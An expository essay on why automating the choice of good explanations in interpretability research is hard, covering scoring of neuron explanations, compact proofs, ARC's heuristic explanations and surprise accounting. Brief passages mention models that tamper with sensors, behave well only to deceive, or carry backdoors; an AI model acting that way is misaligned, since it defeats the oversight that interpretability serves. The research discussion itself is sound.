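# Why it is hard to automate the choice of what counts as a good explanation in interpretability research

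## Finding explanations and choosing between them

Interpretability research is the part of machine learning that tries to explain why a neural network behaves as it does. Developers design a training procedure that adjusts a huge number of internal settings until the outputs come out right, and the finished system works without anyone knowing quite how. Early researchers inspected networks neuron by neuron, which is far too slow for a model with billions of settings. A computer could search for good explanations instead, but only with a way to rank the candidates, and researchers have no agreed formal definition of a good explanation.

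### What there is to explain

A network's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. They stay fixed once the network is in use. Activations are the numbers the network computes between an input and its output, so they change with every input. A neuron is a single position in this computation, and researchers say it fires when its activation is high. Researchers can inspect all of these numbers, but the numbers are hard to interpret because they come without labels.

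Neurons were the natural place to start labelling, but one neuron can respond to several kinds of input, which makes it hard to label. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Many researchers therefore work with features instead. A feature is a pattern in the network's internal activity that they treat as representing one property of the input. The pattern is often a direction in the space of activations, meaning a weighted combination of many neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call a pattern a feature only if its strength predicts whether a concept is present and changing the pattern changes the related behaviour. Even a pattern that passes both tests may be only one of several ways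 the network represents the concept.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is said to produce a given behaviour. In the standard example, a text runs A B C A B, and the model correctly predicts C. In a small language model, one component copies information about each word into the position after it, so the position of C contains information about the first B. At the second B, a later component uses this information to locate C and raises the probability of C as the next word.

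Researchers test such stories by intervention: they change an internal activation, by deleting it or swapping in another value, and see how the output changes. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate the swap with two prompts, "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". The experimenter records an activation during the Italy run, inserts it into the France run and checks whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. If $m$ measures how strongly the network favours Rome over Paris, the normalised effect that Zhao defines becomes

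$$\rho = \frac{m(\text{France run with the swap}) - m(\text{France run})}{m(\text{Italy run}) - m(\text{France run})}.$$

A value near 1 means the swapped activation carries nearly all of the difference between the two runs, and a value near 0 means it carries almost none. The experiment doesn't measure anything the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city. A component with a low value may still be involved, since the network may have a redundant route to the same answer.

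An explanation's target behaviour is the fact about a network that it is meant to explain. This can be broad, like high accuracy on a task, or narrow, like one answer to one prompt or the firing of one neuron. An explanation's faithfulness is how well it matches the computation that the network performs, and most explanations are only partly faithful. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour, and that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once. Interventions on the network cannot determine whether it is better to account for 70% of the variance with ten components or 80% with a hundred.

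### Candidates are cheap

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering a network into three steps, which are decomposing it, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions. For automation, the important distinction is between the first two steps, which produce candidate explanations, and validation, which has to rank them. Sharkey and colleagues criticize researchers for too often skipping validation and treating hypotheses as conclusions.

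Generating candidate explanations is easier to automate than choosing between them. A researcher can show a person or a language model the words on which a neuron fires most strongly and ask what they have in common. But Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which this method also yielded plausible explanations for directions in activation space that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. They also cite a study of the language model BERT in which annotators gave the same direction dramatically different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from. The method can generate a hundred descriptions of one neuron, but the descriptions alone don't show which one is right.

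An automated search for explanations needs a score to raise or lower. The score is a number computed from an explanation and a network. The search proposes a candidate explanation, computes its score, keeps the candidate if the score improved, and tries again. A human researcher can prefer one explanation to another without being able to say why, but a program needs some source for its ranking, and everything it returns will reflect that source.

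### Three explanations of one neuron

In a hypothetical example, a neuron fires on 50 of 1,000 words. Explanation A, "city names", covers 45 of those 50 words and 20 cities on which the neuron does not fire. Explanation B is a list of the 50 words. Explanation C, "proper nouns", covers all 50 words and 150 others. Of the words an explanation covers, precision is the share that make the neuron fire. Of the words that make the neuron fire, recall is the share the explanation covers.

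| Explanation | Words picked out | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Recall | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "city names" | 65 | 20 | 5 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 25 |
| B, list of 50 words | 50 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| C, "proper nouns" | 200 | 150 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 150 |

The proper-noun rule ties for first place on recall, and the city rule comes last. The city rule does much better than the proper-noun rule on precision and total errors. The proper-noun rule makes more errors than the claim that the neuron never fires, which makes 50. The word list ranks first or ties for first on every measure in the table, but hardly anyone would accept it as an explanation, because it only repeats the observations.

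The usual repair is to charge for length. Count each item in an explanation as one entry, and let the score be the number of errors plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each entry, with lower scores better. The city rule then scores $25 + \lambda$ and the list scores $50\lambda$, so the city rule wins when

$$25 + \lambda < 50\lambda, \quad \text{that is, when } \lambda > 25/49 \approx 0.51.$$

The city rule wins if an extra entry is at least about half as bad as a misclassified word. Nothing about the neuron determines whether it is. If the penalty rises above 25, the empty explanation, "it never fires", wins, with 50 errors and no entries.

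A search would also consider candidates beyond the three that a person wrote down. One could be "city names, except these 20, and also these five other words". It makes no errors and has 26 entries, so it scores $26\lambda$, which beats the list at any positive penalty and the plain city rule at any penalty below 1. A researcher who set the penalty at 0.6 to get "city names" would therefore get this 26-entry rule instead.

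Researchers must also choose what counts as one entry. "City names" counts as one because English has a phrase for it. In a vocabulary without that phrase, the rule would need 65 entries and could never score better than the list. This matters for neural networks because, as Barez and colleagues point out, they may represent concepts that people have no words for. Under a score based on English, the simplest account of such a concept could be indistinguishable from a long, arbitrary list.

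Suppose the neuron fires on 50 of 1,000 new words, and both general rules do as well as before. The list picks out none of the new words, so it makes 50 errors, against 25 for the city rule. The list can therefore be rejected without a length penalty, which is a strong reason to test explanations on fresh data. But the plain city rule and the version with 25 exceptions now tie, because none of the exceptions occurs among the new words. The result also depends on where the new words come from. Of the 150 false alarms for "proper nouns", 20 are cities and 130 are other names. In a text that lacked those other names but was otherwise like the first sample, the proper-noun rule would make 20 errors, fewer than the city rule's 25.

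*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tabulates the different scores that earlier studies used to grade descriptions of neurons. Some studies used recall, another used precision, and others used accuracy, F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) or a correlation. In some cases, the correlation was between the neuron's actual firing and the firing that a language model predicted from the description. Two methods can each look better than the other if each is graded with its own score.

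The penalty has a real counterpart too. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a long learned dictionary, in the hope that each entry is a feature. In the common form that Zhao gives, training minimises

$$\|a - \hat{a}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

averaged over many activations. Here $a$ is the original activation, $\hat{a}$ the reconstruction and $z$ the strengths of the dictionary entries in use. This is errors plus a penalty once more, and again someone has to choose $\lambda$: too low and the entries mix several features, too high and the reconstruction loses information. Researchers can cut the errors by making the dictionary larger and sparser, but Sharkey and colleagues observe that the limit of this process is one dictionary entry per datapoint, which is explanation B on a grander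 scale. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, make the trade-off general by splitting the quality of any explanation into faithfulness and complexity, and treating interpretability as a constrained optimisation problem over the two.

### Stand-ins and intuition

The problem is older than most work on circuits. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) surveyed how machine learning researchers judged interpretability and found that the usual approaches rested largely on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They accepted that a judgement that seems reasonable to people has passed a first test, since people are the audience. But intuition leaves too many questions unanswerable, such as whether a model that is simple because it uses few input features is more interpretable than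 one that is simple because it compares each case with a few typical examples.

They proposed three kinds of evaluation. Experts can use the explanations in their real work, such as doctors making diagnoses. Lay people can attempt a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output from an explanation and an input. Or researchers can leave out human subjects and use a formal definition of interpretability as a proxy for the quality of the explanation. They wrote that once such a proxy exists, the remaining challenge is "squarely an optimization problem". Automated search depends on having one. But they considered proxies most appropriate after experiments with people have validated them, and they listed the choice of proxy among the open problems. The neuron example suggests that this validation is harder than it sounds. People who compared "city names" with "proper nouns" might well endorse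 total errors as a score, and an optimiser would then return the list of 50 words, which was never in the comparison.

They argued that people need explanations when they cannot fully specify what they want from a system, as with safety or fairness. If they had a complete specification, they could check the system against it directly. Automating the search for explanations is therefore hard because it requires a precise objective, and the field exists partly because such objectives are missing.

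Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, argued that most work on explainable AI relied only on the researchers' own intuition about what a good explanation is. His direct evidence was a small sample of papers, which he and colleagues had found rarely built on social-science research about explanation. He argued more broadly that the experts who know a model best are badly placed to judge what helps a lay user, and that the social-science literature, of which he surveyed over 250 publications, offered a better guide. He reported that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, and that they rarely expect a complete cause but pick one or two causes out of very many.

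That fits the general dislike of the word list. It supports "city names" less strongly, because Miller was concerned with everyday explanations for ordinary users, and an engineer looking for a rare fault may care most about the five words "city names" doesn't cover. Researchers also still rely on impressions. Barez and colleagues find that they give more attention to whether people can understand an explanation than to whether it is faithful, which rewards explanations for being persuasive.

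Researchers have proposed five main ways to supply the missing ranking of explanations. Some argue that the field should formally define a good explanation before automating the search for one. Others use approximate scores that a computer can calculate, without claiming that these define quality, and fix the scores when a search exploits their flaws. A third group lets an AI agent or judge decide after reading the candidates much as a human reviewer would. A fourth group argues that an explanation is good only for some purpose, or only on balance across several virtues, so explanations should not be ranked by a single number. A fifth group changes the network instead, by choosing a standard that a good explanation should meet and training models whose explanations meet it.

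## The case for defining explanation first, with proofs and surprise as measures

Paul Christiano set out the case for defining explanation first in *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that looks for ways to keep AI systems doing what people intend. He wanted explanations specific enough to distinguish cases where a network makes the same prediction for different reasons. For example, a network that predicts what a camera will record might often predict a smiling human face. Its activations might represent a person in front of the camera, or someone tampering with the camera so that it shows a picture of a person.

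His plan was to define explanation formally, find explanations for important behaviours, and then check whether a new instance of a behaviour happens for the reason an explanation gives. He thought finding the explanations was the main technical risk, and he had no simple account of why it should be feasible. But he argued that a definition would be valuable even if the search failed.

### A search with a computable objective

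If researchers had a formal definition and a checker, a program that computes how well a candidate explanation of a network meets the definition, then finding explanations would be a search problem with an objective that a computer can easily evaluate. The search could still be hard, but machine learning has done very well on problems of this form. Developers train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the parameters in the direction that lowers a score. Christiano hoped to use gradient descent to find explanations too, while the network itself was training.

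A correct definition would be safer to optimize than the proxies that Doshi-Velez and Kim discussed. A search can exploit a flawed proxy, as it would with the list of 50 words, but anything that scores well on a correct definition is a good explanation, however strange it looks.

A definition would also let researchers tell when a search has failed. Without one, someone who studies a network and finds nothing convincing can't tell whether they searched badly or rejected the right explanation because it was ugly. With a checker, they would know how far their best candidate falls short, and they could compare two search methods on the same network. Christiano counted this among the benefits that would remain if finding explanations proved intractable in general. Researchers would still have a precise goal, a measure of progress towards it, and specific cases where the search seems hopeless,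 which could show where the difficulty lies.

Christiano didn't require that people understand the explanations. He considered "find any explanation at all" a much lower bar than finding one a person can follow, and he was willing to consider explanations as large as GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. This avoids the problem of a neuron that responds to a concept with no English name, since only the checker has to read the explanation. But it also makes a flawed definition harder to catch. People rejected the word list because they could read it and see that it was useless, and they might not notice a similar flaw in explanations with billions of parameters. Christiano also acknowledged that his goal could be harder than the usual one in another respect, because an explanation that seems valid to a researcher may not meet the formal definition.

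He anticipated the charge that ARC was playing a shell game by hiding the whole difficulty of alignment inside the step of "finding explanations" and then claiming progress on the other steps. His main reply was that alignment has traditionally been difficult partly for philosophical reasons, because people struggle even to define what they want. Reducing alignment to a well-posed search problem would remove that difficulty, even if the search proved intractable. This reply is fair if ARC can define explanation, but in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, also from late 2022, ARC stated that it did not yet have an adequate notion of it.

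In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano writes that it is very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but he gives less than 50-50 odds that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it by training. By his estimate, then, much of the difficulty may lie in finding the explanations.

### Explanations as short proofs

Mathematical proof is an obvious candidate for a definition, since computers can check proofs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) converted explanations of a network into proofs that the network is accurate. Running a network on every possible input proves how accurate it is without requiring any understanding, but someone who understands the network should be able to prove something similar with less work.

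They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, from different random starting points. Each one reads four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and outputs the largest. There are $64^4$ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, which is few enough to check them all. On average, the networks answered 99.92% correctly.

Each network has one attention head, a component that assigns a weight to each of the four positions and passes on information from each in proportion to its weight. Gross and colleagues found that the weight depends on the size of the number and hardly at all on its position. Increasing the number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so 40 gets about 12 times as much weight as 38. The head then copies the information it has gathered, mostly from the largest number, to the output.

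To turn this account into a proof, they wrote a program $C$ that takes a network's weights and returns a number, and they proved that

$$C(M) \le \text{accuracy}(M) \quad \text{for every network } M \text{ of this type.}$$

The full proof consists of that argument and a record of the program's run on the network. Its length is roughly the amount of computation in the run. If the explanation behind the program is wrong about a network, the program returns a low number but never a false one. The table gives averages over the 151 networks, with computation measured in arithmetic operations.

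| Proof | Understanding it uses | Cost | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | None | $2^{47}$ | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | The network splits into separate paths, and order hardly matters | $2^{25}$ | 0.9531 |
| Sub-cubic | Also, attention rises with the size of the number | $2^{21}$ | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | Almost the same | $2^{21}$ | 0.349 |

The cubic proof relies on the fact that, with this architecture, if the network is right on certain simpler sequences made from the numbers in an input, it is also right on the input. The simpler sequences contain at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other), so the computation grows with the cube of the number of possible values, rather than the fifth power as in brute force. Brute force takes about four million times as much computation as the cubic proof, and its guarantee is less than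 five percentage points higher.

The sub-cubic proof also uses the finding about attention. When the largest number is well above another one, the smaller number's exact value hardly matters, so the proof groups all sufficiently small numbers together and assumes the worst case within the group. This reduces the computation by another factor of 16, but the guarantee falls to 70.2%. The networks are as accurate as before, so the missing 30 points are due entirely to the looseness of the proof.

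The proof in the last row omits an algebraic refinement that gives a tighter bound on a sum when one of its terms barely varies. Omitting it halves the guarantee but leaves the amount of computation about the same. A researcher could know that the term barely varies and still fail to use that fact in the proof, so the guarantee depends partly on the researcher's skill at writing proofs.

Across 102 proof strategies, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs gave looser guarantees. When they compared networks using proofs of the same length, the guarantees were tighter for the networks that the explanation fitted better. In the type of proof with the clearest trend, the fit accounted for about 41% of the variation in tightness.

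### Proofs as a test of rival explanations

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used the method to compare proposed explanations of the same kind of network. These networks take two rearrangements of five objects and output the rearrangement that results from doing one after the other. One published explanation held that each neuron treats whole families of rearrangements alike. Wu and colleagues proposed a fuller explanation that also describes how the neurons combine to produce the answer.

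Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and wrote a proof program for each explanation. The older explanation gave a guarantee of 0% for every network. The new one gave a guarantee of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, but 0% for roughly half. Its proof program took about 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. Wu and colleagues discovered a gap in their own understanding because some of the proofs failed. When they inspected the networks with a 0% guarantee, they found that many departed from the new explanation, for example because they lacked some of the neurons it required.

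In this case, the proofs gave much stronger evidence than interventions had. The researchers who proposed the older explanation had tested it by changing activations, and the results were consistent with it. Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network for which they knew the older explanation could not hold, and got similar results.

A tight guarantee is good evidence for an explanation, but Wu and colleagues do not treat a guarantee of 0% as strong evidence against one. The older explanation makes true observations about all the networks they examined. They may have been needlessly pessimistic when they translated it into a proof, a step they note is informal. A person still has to decide how to put an explanation into a form that can be checked, and a poor translation can give a decent explanation a weak guarantee.

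Compact proofs also produce two numbers, while a search needs a single score. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) measures accuracy by the tightness of the guarantee and simplicity by how much computation the proof takes. Neither the cubic proof nor the sub-cubic proof in the table is better on both measures. To rank them, someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a given reduction in computation, which is the same choice that the penalty $\lambda$ represented for the neuron.

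### Why ARC thinks proof is too strict

ARC funded the work on compact proofs but doesn't expect the method to work for large networks, for reasons Jacob Hilton gave in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024). A proof must cover every interaction between the parts of a network, including those that have nothing to do with why the network behaves as it does. Each of these adds an error term, and the proof has to assume the worst case for every term.

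Gross and colleagues ran into this even in their tiny networks. The attention pattern is close to a simple one, so replacing it with the simple version adds little error. But the network computes the pattern by multiplying several matrices. When they simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became trivial. The errors don't build up like this in practice, but Gross and colleagues could show this only by multiplying out the matrices. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

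More layers make the problem worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to generate compact proofs automatically, in principle, from a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activations of many layers from one shared set of features. Until then, researchers had written a proof by hand for each model and task. Let $\varepsilon_l$ be the bound on the error after layer $l$. The proof builds it up layer by layer:

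$$\varepsilon_l = K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + t_l.$$

Here $K_l$ bounds how much layer $l$ can magnify a difference between two sets of activations, and $t_l$ bounds the new error at that layer. If every layer could double a difference, the bound on an early error would grow about a thousandfold over ten layers, even if the error grew far less on every real input. In a story-writing language model with 33 million parameters, the bounds were informative within a single layer but vacuous for the whole model.

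The same work shows that a formal criterion can be useful even when the guarantee is worthless. Part of $t_l$ comes from several features acting on one neuron at once, and a computer can calculate that part. The researchers added a closely related penalty to the crosscoder's training. The strongest feature's share of the activity at a neuron rose from 30% to 80% on average, while the reconstruction error rose by only about 20%. But at that penalty strength, in the layer they examined, the reconstruction preserved only about half as much of the model's performance as before. The small rise in reconstruction error did not reveal this loss, so someone has to check the effects of this penalty too.

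### Assuming no structure until someone finds it

Hilton traces the trouble to a general difficulty in mathematics: it is hard to prove a lack of structure. Mathematicians expect one in ten of the digits of $\pi$ to be zero, because the digits seem to follow no relevant pattern, but nobody can prove it. The informal argument is that if we treat the digits as random, the best guess is 1/10.

A heuristic explanation makes this kind of reasoning legitimate. It gives a best guess that assumes no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. Unlike the conclusion of a proof, the guess can be revised when someone finds more structure. Its numerical estimate of a network's behaviour is mechanistic because it comes from the network's structure rather than from a sample of its outputs.

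Interpretability researchers already reason like this. In Hilton's example, one curve-detecting neuron in an image network feeds into a later one. Researchers look at the weights between the two and conclude that the first helps activate the second. To prove this, they would have to rule out any other neuron that cancels the effect. In practice, they assume no such neuron exists unless someone finds one.

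ARC tried the approach on the networks that find the largest of several numbers. Its heuristic explanation roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms that the proof bounds. Hilton reports that the estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees did.

Heuristic explanations lose the protection that the inequality gave, which was that leaving something out of a proof could only weaken the guarantee. Leaving something out of a heuristic explanation can push the estimate in either direction, so a search could collect structure that makes a network look safe and miss structure that makes it look dangerous. ARC calls this problem cherry-picking and listed it among its open problems in October 2024. Hilton hoped to reach reliable conclusions by searching thoroughly for structure, but researchers would then need to know how much of the structure they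 had found.

### Counting surprise in bits

Hilton's proposed measure is surprise accounting. The idea is to ask how surprising the target behaviour still is to someone who has the explanation. An event with probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of surprise, so a coin landing heads carries one bit and a certainty carries none. The total has two parts:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise of the behaviour given the explanation}.$$

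The surprise of the explanation counts its free parameters, the choices within it that just happened to work out, and corresponds to the length of a proof. The surprise that remains after the explanation corresponds to the looseness of the proof's guarantee. Both are in bits, so the search can minimise their sum.

Hilton's worked example is a circuit of logic gates. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The circuit has eight inputs. The top and bottom halves each combine all of them in pairs through seven gates until one value is left. A final gate combines the two values. The behaviour to explain is that the circuit always outputs TRUE, even though its gates look random.

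With **no explanation** of the circuit, each output could equally well be TRUE or FALSE, so each TRUE carries one bit of surprise. There are $2^8 = 256$ possible inputs, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

**The final gate.** The last gate is an OR gate, which outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs. Noticing that it is OR and not AND costs one bit. Each TRUE output now has a probability of 0.75, so the total is

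$$1 + 256\log_2\frac{1}{0.75} \approx 107.25 \text{ bits.}$$

Every connection in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the first layer, if one connection in a pair has a NOT gate, the other doesn't. In later layers, either both have one or neither does. Recording "same" or "different" for each of the 15 pairs takes 15 bits.

This tells us that the two halves tend to disagree. Paired values in the first layer are exact opposites, with a correlation of −1. At the next layer, the opposition survives if one gate of the pair is AND and the other is OR, and it disappears if they are the same type. Nobody has yet pointed out a pattern in the types, so on average the correlation halves at each layer, to −0.5, −0.25 and finally −0.125 at the last gate. If two values are each TRUE half the time and have correlation $c$, they are both FALSE with probability $(1+c)/4$. The final OR gate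 therefore outputs TRUE with probability $1 - 0.875/4 = 0.78125$, and the total becomes

$$16 + 256\log_2\frac{1}{0.78125} \approx 107.17 \text{ bits.}$$

The extra 15 bits have bought a reduction of only slightly more than 15 bits.

Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. There are seven such pairs, so this adds seven more bits. The two halves now stay opposite through every layer, so the bottom half always outputs the reverse of the top half. Since "something or its opposite" is always TRUE, nothing is left to explain.

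| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| And the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| And the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The score drops at every step, but a search could easily get stuck. Suppose it found the pattern of AND and OR gates before the pattern of NOT gates. With no information about the NOT gates, the two halves would be as likely to agree as to disagree, so the seven bits would not help and the total would rise to 114.25. A search that kept only improvements would discard this pattern, although it is an essential part of the best explanation.

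### What happens to a lookup table

Counting in bits handles the list of 50 words better than the length penalty did. Suppose we know that the neuron fires on 50 of the 1,000 words. Saying which 50 takes

$$\log_2\binom{1000}{50} \approx 282 \text{ bits.}$$

The list puts all 282 bits into the explanation, so it scores the same as no explanation at all. "City names" leaves about 97 bits outside the explanation, which specify which 20 of its 65 words are false alarms and which 5 of the remaining 935 words it misses. It beats the list as long as the phrase takes fewer than 185 bits. This measure doesn't require choosing $\lambda$, and the awkward version with 25 exceptions ties with plain "city names" because the exceptions take as many bits inside the explanation as outside it.

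This calculation is only an analogy, because it compares descriptions of when the neuron fires, whereas surprise accounting is about why the network's weights make it fire then. "It always outputs TRUE" is a very short description of the circuit's behaviour, but it doesn't explain why the gates behave that way, so all 256 bits of surprise remain.

Hilton applies the same principle to a network that has memorised facts. If the network also generalises, an explanation that uses the general pattern may have a lower total than a table of the facts. If no explanation has a lower total, the table is good enough. This seems right for a fact like which surname follows "Barack", since there is nothing deeper in the network to find.

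But accepting some facts as brute facts is risky. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, argued in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) that ARC would have to draw a line between the facts it explains and the facts it accepts. Matolcsi was content to leave "Obama" after "Barack" unexplained. But if ARC also accepted as a brute fact that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, it could miss a model that behaves well only in order to deceive. ARC replied in 2026 that it no longer needs such a line. It now aims to explain everything that is purely computation, accept only facts about the data, and prefer simple facts. "The model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a preference for simple facts would rule it out. This answer depends on having a good way to measure how complicated a fact is.

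Surprise accounting also suggests when to stop looking for a better explanation. Hilton built the circuit by filling in the top half at random, copying it in negated form to make the bottom half, and joining the halves with an OR gate. A random circuit would have had about a one in $2^{23}$ chance of matching this pattern, so his construction put in about 23 bits of optimisation. The best explanation also has a total surprise of 23 bits. When the two figures match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. If the total were still 107 bits, that would suggest that some structure remained to be found.

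Under the rule, researchers should also sometimes stop before they have a proof. If the circuit implemented a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input until the output looks random, Hilton would not expect any explanation to do better than treating the output as random.

The amount of optimisation is much harder to count for a trained network than for the circuit, where Hilton knew the figure because he had built it. Only some of the structure that training produces is relevant to any one behaviour. He expects that a search for explanations will have to run alongside training to account for how the network was optimised, including any backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes the network misbehave).

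### Who sets the prices

The 23 bits depend on how we count the bits for each step. Hilton counted one bit for each of the 15 pairs of connections and one for each of the seven pairs of gates, as if someone had tossed a coin for every pair. But his own description of the pattern is much shorter. The NOT gates are always different in the first layer and always the same in the other three, which takes four bits, one per layer. The AND and OR gates are always opposite, which takes one bit. With one more bit for the final gate, the full explanation would take six bits.

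The lower bit counts affect more than the final total. If the pattern of NOT gates counts as four bits, it would reduce the total from 107.25 to about 96.17. A step that barely helped under Hilton's counts becomes a clear improvement, so a search might take a different route. The stopping rule changes too, because six bits of explanation seem mismatched with 23 bits of optimisation unless the optimisation is recounted in the same way.

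Both ways of assigning bits are reasonable, but they assume different things about where the circuit came from. If it was drawn from random circuits, a bottom half that mirrors the top half is an enormous coincidence, and Hilton's 23 bits are about right. If it came from engineers who often reuse a negated copy of a design, the mirroring is much less surprising. A neural network could be compared with networks that have random weights or with networks that developers trained on similar data, and nothing in the network determines which comparison is right.

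For the neuron, the result still depends on the vocabulary, as it did under the length penalty. Picking "city names" out of a dictionary of 100,000 phrases takes about 17 bits, which makes the explanation much shorter than the list. Without such a phrase, specifying the 65 words takes about 343 bits, which brings the total to about 440, and the list is shorter. Measuring in bits determines how to weigh errors against complexity, but somebody still has to supply the vocabulary.

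Hilton proposed to automate the search by giving a general template for explanations free parameters, such as the "same" and "different" labels in the circuit, and using gradient descent to find the values with the lowest total surprise. Before the search begins, the template's designer would have to set how many bits of surprise each kind of structure adds. This is less arbitrary than choosing $\lambda$, because the number of bits is a claim about how probable a structure is, and researchers could correct it if the structure turned out to be common. But they would need a way to work out those probabilities for real networks. In October 2024, ARC still described surprise accounting as "an informal framework with many missing details". Much of its work since then has gone into a different standard, the matching sampling principle, under which ARC asks whether mechanistic estimates can do at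 least as well as random sampling.

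## Attempts to write the definition down

ARC reached the matching sampling principle after two attempts to define heuristic explanation more directly. In both, its researchers wanted a program that would do for heuristic explanations what a proof checker does for proofs.

### A program that weighs arguments

A proof checker takes a statement and a purported proof, then accepts or rejects the proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes a counterpart called a heuristic estimator, which takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess based on them. It takes a set because no single argument settles the question. If Alice gives a reason to think a claim is true and Bob gives a reason to think it is false, the estimator has to combine the two.

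The main rule is to treat two things as unrelated until an argument relates them, so that

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \approx P(A)\,P(B).$$

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. About one in $\ln N$ of the whole numbers up to $N$ is prime. If whether $x$ is prime were unrelated to whether $x+2$ is prime, there would be about $N/(\ln N)^2$ twin prime pairs up to $N$. That estimate grows without limit, so the heuristic answer is that there are infinitely many twin primes, but nobody has proved this.

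The same reasoning predicts just as many pairs of primes that differ by one. This is badly wrong, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. A good estimator should drop the prediction as soon as it is given this argument. For twin primes, the known corrections raise the estimate by only about 30%.

Christiano and his co-authors listed six properties that an estimator should have. It should estimate a constant correctly, and its estimate of a sum should be the sum of its estimates. If an argument proves that a quantity is not negative, the estimate should not be negative. Repeating or reordering the arguments, or adding an irrelevant one, should not change the estimate. Finally, the estimator should presume that two quantities are independent when the arguments give no reason to think they are related.

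Even the simplest of these properties rule out some natural candidates. Suppose an estimator returns the midpoint of the range the arguments have proved. Let $A$ and $B$ each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. The estimator then assigns probability 1/2 to each of the four combinations of values. Exactly one combination must hold, so the four probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 2.

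Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. Two of the six were also informal, since they depend on what makes an argument irrelevant and what counts as a reason to think two quantities are related. For logic circuits, their best candidate tracked whichever correlations the arguments specified, but it often returned probabilities below 0 or above 1.

They also wanted the estimator to reject spurious arguments, but they had no definition of one. Their substitute was to collect cases like the twin primes, where a large change to the accepted estimate would astonish mathematicians. Once the estimator has been given the accepted argument, its answer should stay about the same whatever else it is given. They planned to keep a large private set of cases for testing, because the published answers could be built into an estimator. This is a sensible test, but it relies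 on mathematicians already agreeing about which arguments are good, and there is no such agreement for the behaviour of a large neural network.

A definition cannot require every valid argument to improve the estimate, because some valid arguments make it worse. Suppose $A$, $B$ and $C$ are each $+1$ or $-1$, and the estimator starts with a guess of 0 for their sum. A proof that $A = 1$ should raise the guess to 1. But if $B$ and $C$ are both $-1$, the true sum is $-1$, so the proof has moved the estimate further from the truth. Someone who chooses arguments to mislead the estimator will usually succeed, which is why it is so hard to write a definition that rules out cherry-picking.

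### A condition that favoured the worse estimator

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) added the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, because it should already have corrected any error it could predict.

Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101}, \sqrt{102}, \ldots, \sqrt{120}$. With no information about the digits, the best guess for each is 4.5, so the estimate for all twenty is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. After proofs for all twenty digits, it is 78, which is correct. Before it reads any proofs, the estimator shouldn't expect to move in either direction, so its guess about its own later estimate should also be 90. In general, if $\Pi'$ is some of the arguments in a larger set $\Pi$, and $G(Y \mid \Pi)$ is the estimate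 of $Y$ given $\Pi$, then

$$G\big(G(Y \mid \Pi) \mid \Pi'\big) = G(Y \mid \Pi').$$

An estimator might satisfy this equation just by detecting questions about its own future estimates and answering them with its current estimate, without reasoning any better about anything else. The equation is also awkward to use when designing an estimator, because even its simplest consequences refer to the estimator's own code.

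Christiano and colleagues therefore tried a condition that does not mention the estimator's view of itself. Take a large collection of similar quantities $Y$, an estimator $f$, and some easily computed predictor $X$. They call $f$ accurate with respect to $X$ if, on average over the collection,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - f(Y))\,X\big] = 0.$$

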